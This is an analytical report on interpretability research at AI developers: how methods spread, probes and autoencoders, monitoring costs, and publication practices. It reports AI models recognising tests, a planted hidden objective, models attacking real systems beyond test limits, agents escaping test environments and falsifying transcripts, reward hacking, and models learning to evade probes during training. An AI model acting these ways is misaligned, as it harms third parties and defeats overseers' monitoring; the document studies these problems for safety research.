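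There is little evidence that one developer's interpretability research prompts another to start its own. Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had interpretability teams when Anthropic published its best-known papers. Those papers probably influenced which methods the teams tried and may have helped them win resources, but publication dates can't establish either effect.

### People, training programmes and open models

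Chris Olah helped found the field of interpretability. According to Amodei, Olah worked on it first at Google and then at OpenAI, and the founders of Anthropic made it central to the new company. Olah's early research was on image models. At Anthropic, which he co-founded, the interpretability group turned to language models and in 2021 worked out some of the mathematics needed to study them.

Nanda co-wrote that 2021 work and later came to lead the team at Google DeepMind. Others have moved towards Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-4 study had nine authors, two of whom have since appeared on Anthropic papers: Jan Leike on the one about probes and Jeff Wu on the one about natural language autoencoders.

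Hiring an experienced researcher differs from publishing because the old employer loses the skill that the new one gains. A developer that answers Amodei's invitation by recruiting from Anthropic may get results sooner without adding much to the field's total capacity. *Reverse engineering* puts the number of full-time researchers in its area at only 100 to 200, so losing a few can matter to a team.

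Methods also spread through training programmes. In early 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a study of whether sparse autoencoders make better probes. It began as a two-week project under Nanda in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with established ones. Kantamneni went on to help lead Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders, while Engels joined Google DeepMind and worked on the Gemini probes, which use a technique from the study. Nanda's mentoring therefore helped train a researcher for a rival as well as one for his own company, and no publication policy would have prevented that.

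Downloadable models let outsiders do interpretability research without joining a developer. In October 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released 256 sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1. They used a modified version of the top-k rule from a study that OpenAI, which keeps its best models private, had published about four months earlier. Fudan is not a commercial developer, so this example does not show whether Chinese companies use such methods on the models they sell.

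Some of what researchers know never becomes a full paper. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability team shared early experiments and minor observations, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. These notes contain the kind of practical detail that helps other teams avoid false starts. Researchers also read each other's drafts. Amodei thanks McGrath of Goodfire for comments on his essay inviting competitors to invest. Lindsey and Nanda, who work for rival companies, also co-wrote the review of open problems with Sharkey and colleagues.

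### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Researchers also learn from each other which approaches to abandon. In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. The team would instead choose problems that mattered for the safety of very advanced AI and measure its progress on concrete tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

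One reason was disappointment with both their own and other people's ambitious research. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, which involved large models reasoning at length in writing and acting over many steps. Newer models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone was testing them.

Much of the disappointment came from sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent a large part of 2024 on. It had measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how accurate an autoencoder had to be before it was useful. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on features to cope better with unfamiliar text, but this was mostly false. It concluded that sparse autoencoders were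 good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but that the field was investing too much in them.

The team's main example of the new approach came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. Lindsey's group found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite the effort put into them.

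In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda described this work as one of the case studies that had influenced him most. But it can't have started the change, because Nanda had already stopped hoping for full reverse-engineering when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast in July 2025, before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's result seems to have confirmed a change already in progress and given other researchers a vivid example of it.

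The change also helps explain Google DeepMind's interest in probes. Five of the eight people who signed the announcement co-wrote the Gemini paper a month later. The team kept what it had already built, however, and released Gemma Scope 2 in the same month as the announcement. A developer can therefore keep supplying a method to others after deciding that its own researchers' time is better spent elsewhere.

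### Anthropic's change of direction and the 2027 goal

Anthropic's announcement came a year and two days after Google DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's priorities had shifted over the preceding year, so the shift probably began around the time of Google DeepMind's post or soon after.

Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what Anthropic's models had started to do. Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking" at the time. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both developments made it more urgent to look at activations directly. Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms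 has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has proved easier.

Google DeepMind had put more weight on the failures of older research than Anthropic, which put more on new needs. The two companies had similar models and faced similar technical obstacles, their researchers knew each other's work, and Lindsey's success with Sonnet 4.5 had become Google DeepMind's main example. Practical work at Anthropic had influenced Google DeepMind's public argument, which may then have made it easier for people at Anthropic to favour such work over a complete map of the model. Anthropic's change was therefore not just a response to its competitor.

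Anthropic now bases monitors for its production models on tools that turn activations into text, which is progress towards Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. But according to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. With about a year left at most, Anthropic looks unlikely to meet the goal as Amodei worded it. It is too early to judge Amodei's more cautious bet, that there will be a reliable diagnostic tool by some time between 2030 and 2035.

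It would also be hard to tell whether Anthropic had succeeded. Researchers can plant 100 flaws in a set of models and count how many their tools find, but "most model problems" includes flaws that nobody has imagined. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people more subtly. A competitor deciding whether Anthropic's tools work well enough to copy would have the same difficulty.

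### A return to neurons

In the autumn of 2026, researchers began to question the assumption behind sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published by Goodfire, argues that most individual neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata had studied image models with Olah at OpenAI and had accepted that superposition was why so many neurons seemed meaningless. He now thinks the researchers misread the evidence. In the image model they studied most, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after some ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

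Within weeks, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them working through its fellowship programme, published similar conclusions about language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes the word "John" in questions about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases.

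This was probably another case of parallel research, given the short gap and the amount of work in both projects. It is too early to say that sparse autoencoders were a mistake, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

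Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders, compared them with alternatives and moved most of its effort elsewhere. A developer that had responded to Anthropic's 2024 papers by putting all its interpretability researchers on sparse autoencoders would have been less able to discover that a simpler method worked. This experience counts against matching a rival's programme too closely. A competitor would do better to copy DeepMind's practice of testing a method against alternatives than to copy any developer's choice of method.

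### What a paper does not pass on

Goodfire's result also illustrates how a lack of access to models limits what outsiders can learn. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher testingthewaters, praises the work but points out that nobody outside the large developers knows whether it applies to those developers' models, whose designs are secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each check this on their own powerful models, so they can learn more from a published method than a university can.

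Ai2, a nonprofit that releases fully open models, argues in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that many research questions require a model's training data and copies saved during training, as well as its weights, the internal settings that determine its behaviour. In one example it gives, researchers used the data and saved copies to show that paraphrased test questions in the training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Outsiders could not do the same for Claude or Gemini, even with a perfect description of the method.

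Monitoring requires yet another kind of data. Google DeepMind trained and tested its probes on requests labelled by cybersecurity experts and on traffic from its own products. Anthropic used about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of a model, and tested the finished system on a month of live traffic. A rival can read how the companies used this data, but would have to collect its own.

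Computing power is another barrier, more so for some methods than others. Training the original Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, and its stored activations filled about 20 petabytes. Gemma Scope 2 needed about 110 petabytes. Once Google DeepMind had released the results, others could use them for almost nothing, but only on Gemma. Probes need far less computation, but Kramár and colleagues found that training one directly on very long prompts took 22 times as much as training on short ones. Their better design avoided most of the extra computation, and anyone who reads the paper can now use it.

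Judgement may be the hardest thing to copy. Smith and colleagues describe working with a model's internals as a skill their field has built up, and they attribute much of the Sonnet 4.5 project's success to the choice of problem. A paper on that project can explain how to subtract a direction from the activations, but it is much less help in recognising that a perfect test score is suspicious or deciding to try a simple method before a complicated one.

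Some of this skill may soon matter less. One of the best probes in the Gemini study came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score well. Starting from an existing probe design, it found one that performed about as well as the researchers' own. A developer with plenty of computing power but few interpretability specialists could use such a system to catch up on well-defined tasks. The developer would still need someone to choose the tasks and notice when a high score was misleading.

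## Whether interpretability gives its owner an advantage

Google DeepMind and Anthropic now both favour interpretability research with practical benefits. Such work could help a developer find faults in its models, monitor them more cheaply, train them better, and attract customers. Each benefit is best measured against the best method that does not involve interpretability, because a rival could use that method instead.

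### Finding hidden faults

When Amodei wrote that interpretability had helped teams find a planted flaw, he was referring to an auditing game at Anthropic, which Marks and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a version of Claude on documents about the supposed quirks of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these quirks, and it began to exploit others too. It ended up with dozens of odd habits and one underlying objective, to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

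Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three that found it had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data, and prompts designed to bring out strange behaviour. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its replies. Access to the weights and training data helped a great deal, but the game does not show how much of the help came from interpretability. When Marks and colleagues later compared individual techniques, searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

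Anthropic has since pointed out that the successful interpretability tools worked by leading the auditor to the training data behind the problem. Investigators can't count on finding such data, because it may be extremely rare or no particular set of examples may be to blame. Anthropic therefore ran the game again with AI agents as auditors, without giving them the training data. Agents with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, found the objective in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Agents without them succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

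A success rate of 12 percent is more useful if a developer can make many attempts. If ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 72 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent at a success rate of 3 percent. But most of the ten would still give a wrong answer or none, so someone would have to test each proposed explanation. The model in the game was also an older, small one with a deliberate flaw, and Anthropic itself treats the result with caution.

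The method has found at least one fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions of its activations and found that it persistently represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led them to training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses had not. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". A developer that can trace such a fault quickly has a better product, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk.

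Anthropic also used the descriptions to estimate how often Claude recognises a test without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16 percent of the time, although Claude never voiced any. The figure was 26 percent of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a common test of programming ability, and below 1 percent in real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model "believed", but they vary as expected. Signs of suspicion became less frequent when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic.

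The descriptions can be wrong. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, one of them quoted a line about a white jacket that was not there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the overall quality of their autoencoders by how well the second model rebuilds an activation $h$ from its description:

$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

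Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ is the average of all activations. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, which leaves a good deal unexplained. Even a high score would not guarantee that a particular sentence is true. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more reliable, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means.

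### Explaining what went wrong

Claude models have gained access to real computer systems several times during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. Each time, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching text. In the largest search, a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Activations would have been harder to search, because a developer that has kept only the text has to run the model on it again to recover them.

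Explaining an incident is a different task from finding it, and Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into explaining incidents. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives some idea of how far investigators can get without looking inside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations.

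The institute's researchers investigated the incident themselves in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They rebuilt the situation in simulation and studied the model's actions, written reasoning and answers to questions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

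Outsiders thus learned a lot from behaviour alone. But an invalid justification does not show whether the model had made an honest mistake or was excusing something it had represented as harmful. Activations might help to distinguish the two, which gives Anthropic an advantage over an investigator who sees only text. A description of activations may be wrong, though, so it would not settle the matter on its own.

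OpenAI's largest incident suggests that a developer can have an interpretability team and not use it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched OpenAI's 51-page report on the breach and the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator, and found no instance of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of those it evaluated. METR could not query the main model afterwards, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

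A word search cannot prove that nobody at OpenAI examined the model's activations. The incident is also a weaker argument for interpretability than it may seem. OpenAI reported that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. If so, the easiest remedy was to turn on a tool the company already had.

### Monitoring at lower cost

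The clearest cost figures come from the Gemini probes, which matched language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) applies the same kind of tool to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts on three common tests of AI agents. It counted a wide range of behaviour, including copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, so these figures are not the rate at which models broke into the grader.

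To find a signal of reward hacking, Goodfire wrote simple examples of code with and without it, and subtracted the average activation for one set from the average for the other:

$$w=\bar{h}_{\text{hacking}}-\bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of $(3,1)$ in the hacking examples and $(1,1)$ in the ordinary ones. The difference between these averages is $w=(2,0)$. A new activation's score is its dot product with $w$, so $(2.5,4)$ scores 5 and $(1,4)$ scores 2. The second number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same in both sets. To check what the direction stood for, Goodfire looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another about a program that cheated at drawing maps by hiding information in an image.

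Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training examples and catch cases that language models miss when reading the written reasoning. Catching these cases makes the probes useful even if they are less accurate overall. Suppose a language model catches 80 of 100 hacks and a probe catches 70, including 10 that the language model missed. Together they catch 90, and the probe adds very little to the cost. A developer could then pause a training run when the probes detect a hack and fix the faulty tasks that allowed it.

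Interpretability competes with other ways of detecting misuse, though. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of those it labeled high priority. The method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

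Even a 1 percent false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7 percent of flags would be right. Like the probes in Gemini and Claude, self-assessment works best as a low-compute filter before a more careful check.

A competitor that mainly wants to catch misuse by customers could therefore save a lot of money without employing any interpretability researchers. The case for probes is stronger when the model may be misbehaving, because a deceptive model's assessment of its own conduct is unreliable. Self-assessment improves as models improve, but models might also get better at misleading.

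### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

Google DeepMind found that ordinary probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. In an informal update in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described one of the experiments that made the team less enthusiastic about autoencoders. They had expected probes built on an autoencoder's features to handle unfamiliar prompts better than probes built directly on activations, because a probe that relied on a few features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

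The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text intended to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, using jailbreaks and ways of making prompts harmless that were not in the training data.

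An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe that used a single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training examples and did well on similar prompts, but it did noticeably worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar ones.

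The researchers also trained probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, to find out whether it had lost useful information. Compared with a probe on the original activations, the scores fell by these amounts:

| Source of the reconstruction | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope autoencoder | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Same autoencoder after further training on chat data | 0.002 | 0.039 |

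On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on original activations ranked about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order. With the Gemma Scope reconstruction, the error rate rose to about one pair in 20. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered for recognising harmful intent, though the loss was almost undetectable on familiar prompts.

Sparse autoencoders did help the researchers find accidental clues in the data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the comparison. This also helped the ordinary probe, so the results slightly understate what the autoencoder contributed.

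A simpler method might have done the same job. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple alternatives could match sparse autoencoders at identifying accidental patterns and poor-quality data. An Anthropic study of requests related to biological weapons found a slight advantage for autoencoders, mainly because it combined evidence from the whole prompt before classifying it. Smith and colleagues suspected that better-designed ordinary probes could do the same.

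One explanation for these failures is that an autoencoder can rebuild activations accurately without finding the concepts a model uses. Suppose a model represents "red" and "apple" separately, but the two usually appear together. An autoencoder with a single "red apple" feature will rebuild most activations well and still miss both concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

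In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues explain the mixed results much as Google DeepMind's team did: autoencoders are good for discovering unknown concepts but less so for acting on known ones. The question-mark feature fits this explanation, as does the auditing game, in which the teams did not know what they were looking for. For a competitor, this suggests using ordinary probes to detect known problems and keeping autoencoders for investigations, with a simple text search run alongside to check whether the autoencoders add anything.

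### Improving how models learn

Goodfire's broader ambition is to use interpretability to control what a model learns, which it calls "intentional design". Its work on Olmo, Ai2's open language model, is a modest example. One stage of Olmo's training used pairs of responses to teach the model which kind to prefer. According to Ai2, this stage improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions in the form of a story.

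Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs of responses in which the preferred one encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes to the data meant to reduce harmful compliance while keeping the other improvements. Using the same method, Goodfire also found a trivial change that developers would be unlikely to test for: training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

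Finding side effects before a full training run could save a developer money and spare it embarrassment. Suppose a run costs $2 million and a quarter of runs need repeating because of an unexpected side effect. A method that prevented half of those repeats would save $250,000 per run on average. Goodfire relied on Ai2's openness about how it trained Olmo. Large developers have the same access to their own models, so they could apply the published method without Goodfire's help.

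A developer could go further and train a model on what a probe detects, for instance by reducing the model's reward for each detected hack. The standard objection is that this spoils the probe as a check. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, a hack earns 1, and the developer subtracts 0.8 for each detected hack. A detected hack then earns 0.2, which is less than honest work earns, but an undetected hack still earns 1. Training may therefore produce either an honest model or a model whose hacks no longer register along the probe's direction, and the probe would detect nothing in either case.

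The objection is weaker if the developer uses the probe to find faulty data or tasks, as Goodfire proposes, and never rewards the model for a low score. Some pressure to evade the probe remains if the developer keeps retraining until the score is low. But evasion has far fewer chances to develop when the developer picks the lowest-scoring of ten training runs than when it adjusts the model to lower the score at every step.

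The developer can also include the signal in training more safely by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model that reads the trained model's output. The trained model can then affect the copy's activations only through the text it writes, though it might learn to write text that misleads the copy. The developer can keep other detectors out of training as well and use them only for the final check, but detectors that rely on similar signals may still all fail together.

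Another claim is that interpretability leads to better model designs. The usual examples are H3 (2022) and Hyena (2023), two alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. H3's designers used a small artificial test of this ability to find out why an existing alternative was worse at language than the transformer, then built H3 to pass the test. Hyena's designers also used such tests to guide their work.

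Interpretability may deserve little credit for this. H3's designers also used a test of recalling paired items, and a researcher could have thought of either test without tracing a circuit. Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer in leading models. Even if interpretability deserves full credit, the benefit went to people who had read Anthropic's work and not to Anthropic, so the two designs are better examples of a spillover than of a competitive advantage. Whether developers should publish findings that might speed up AI progress is a separate question.

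### Whether customers pay for it

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in the filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If interpretability had become the unique commercial advantage that Amodei hoped for, the filing would have been a natural place to advertise it.

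*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who covers AI, lists ten main takeaways from the document, and none is about interpretability. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, when customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's new one was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent in three months, to $16.8 billion.

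This evidence is indirect. The filing could discuss interpretability at length without the subject reaching one reader's top ten, and some customers may choose Claude partly because they trust Anthropic's safety research. But Mowshowitz's account suggests that sales depend on how well the models work, and it gives no sign that explanations have opened the markets Amodei described in finance and mortgage lending.

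The evidence of demand for particular tools is better. Goodfire sells Silico, which has versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. In 2025 it reported that Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, was using its probes to detect personal information in messages. The probes gave Rakuten an accurate filter, but not an explanation of why a model had made a decision. Customers who can buy such tools from a specialist also have less reason to switch to the developer that invented the method. However, talks about acquiring Goodfire suggest that its expertise has some value to a buyer.

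Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, considers interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for safe behaviour. The Hugging Face breach supports the claim that it isn't necessary, if OpenAI is right that monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm in time. The claim that it isn't sufficient is hard to dispute, since knowing why a model attacks real people does not stop it from doing so. Interpretability could still prevent some accidents, and it becomes more valuable if written reasoning gets harder to monitor, as Lindsey fears.

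Kapoor's view may matter more for sales than for safety. A bank that wants a reliable model can check its error rate, and may not care whether the developer used interpretability to reduce it. If so, interpretability would earn money only indirectly, through a better model or cheaper monitoring, and a competitor that got the same results by other means would be at no disadvantage.

### What a rival could copy

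Cheap monitoring is the best-supported advantage and also the easiest to copy. A competent engineer could reproduce Goodfire's probe in an afternoon, because it is built by subtracting one average from another. Adapting the probe to the developer's own models would take much longer, but a few engineers with access to the company's traffic and training runs could do it without a large research programme.

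Anthropic probably could not have kept the idea behind natural language autoencoders secret for long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. Anthropic has also made its code public, so a rival mainly lacks experience, which it can gain only by auditing its own models.

The results of an audit are harder to transfer than the method. A competitor that reads about Opus 4.6 may think to check its own training data for half-translated examples, but it will not learn about faults peculiar to its own models. A developer that relied entirely on Anthropic's papers could have excellent tools and still not know why its own model had started answering in Russian. The need to investigate such faults is the strongest commercial reason to keep investigators in-house.

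## What developers publish and what they keep back

Competitors can copy Anthropic's probes and natural language autoencoders because Anthropic chose to describe them. It is harder to know how much the leading developers have learned but not described. The evidence comes mostly from counting published papers and from statements by people who have worked at the companies.

### Counts of safety papers

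*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to one subject. The most common subject, with 31 papers, was improving the way models learn from human feedback. Interpretability came second with 19, followed by robustness to unusual inputs and attacks (10) and tests for dangerous properties (9).

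Delaney and colleagues write that Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, but their total is 19. The 12 and 17 probably date from before they corrected an error in their code that had left out some papers. If so, Anthropic's share was between 63 and 74 percent, depending on who wrote the two extra papers.

They suggest that this lead may reflect Anthropic's history and values more than incentives that every developer faces. They think most customers hardly notice progress in interpretability, though it impresses the researchers a company wants to hire. A law requiring AI decisions to be explainable could benefit the developer that best understood its models, but developers might also fear that progress in interpretability would bring such a law sooner. Their view of the commercial case was less confident than the one Amodei put forward seven months later.

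*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition of safety that also covered the reliability of products already in use. It counted 383 safety and reliability papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft from January 2020 to March 2025. These made up about 16 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12 percent at six American universities. Google DeepMind published 969 generative AI papers of all kinds to OpenAI's 64 and Anthropic's 62, but its figure includes papers from the rest of Google.

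Google DeepMind wrote more safety papers than any of the universities, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety research had more citations. Citation totals can depend heavily on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues' data left out OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise the total for all of OpenAI's research from 17,709 to about 31,000.

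*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives more recent figures for the whole field but does not break them down by developer. Interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Over the same period, work on robustness, defences, limiting capabilities and modelling threats rose from 18 to 60 percent. The number of interpretability papers still rose if the total number of safety papers grew by more than 72 percent in those five years, which seems very likely. The 2020 percentages are also uncertain, because they would fit a sample of only 34 papers.

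### What a count leaves out

Counting papers gives a project as large as Gemma Scope the same weight as a small study of probes. Delaney and colleagues included only papers, so their rules would exclude an informal post such as Google DeepMind's discouraging March 2025 report on sparse autoencoders, even though it may have saved other teams months of work.

The rules for assigning papers to developers matter too. Suppose a paper has four authors and only the last works at OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues would credit OpenAI with a quarter of the paper. Delaney and colleagues would credit OpenAI only if the paper appeared on its website, because they otherwise went by the first author's employer.

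Unpublished work is the largest gap. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their database on moderating and filtering what models produce. The large developers do a great deal of both, so most of what they know must be unpublished. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Strauss and colleagues attribute the secrecy about products in use to competition and the fear of lawsuits, since detailed records could reveal bias or privacy leaks. Developers seem to publish much more about research than about precautions. A competitor relying on their papers would learn how to build a monitor but not how often monitors fail in practice.

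Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that AI research output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may have been holding papers back from competitors, or that its researchers may have been busy with Gemini.

### What current and former staff say

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in the MATS training programme, summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. The account of the company's motives is hearsay from former researchers, who told the newspaper that it had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than other models.

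A six-month embargo, added to the seven to nine months that rivals have typically taken to build on a published design, would leave them 13 to 15 months behind. But the embargo does not seem to have applied to all of Google DeepMind's interpretability research. The Gemini probe paper of January 2026 borrowed an idea published in June 2025, so it can't have been held for six months unless the team did the work in about a month.

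Three people who have worked at OpenAI have publicly described their experience of how it publishes safety research. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025, after leaving the company, that most of its safety work was unpublished and that it should do more to get the work out. Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's study of features in GPT-4, wrote that "most of the x-risk relevant research done at openai is published", where "x-risk" means risk to humanity's survival. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to such risks.

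These statements conflict less than they seem to. French-Owen was describing all safety work, and most of what he saw concerned practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and the misuse of models to make biological weapons. If, for example, OpenAI published 20 of 90 such projects and 8 of 10 projects on risks to humanity's survival, French-Owen and Gao would both be right. Adler's experience doesn't contradict Gao's claim either, since a paper can meet resistance and still be published. Gao also warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring such pressure, so his freedom may not be typical.

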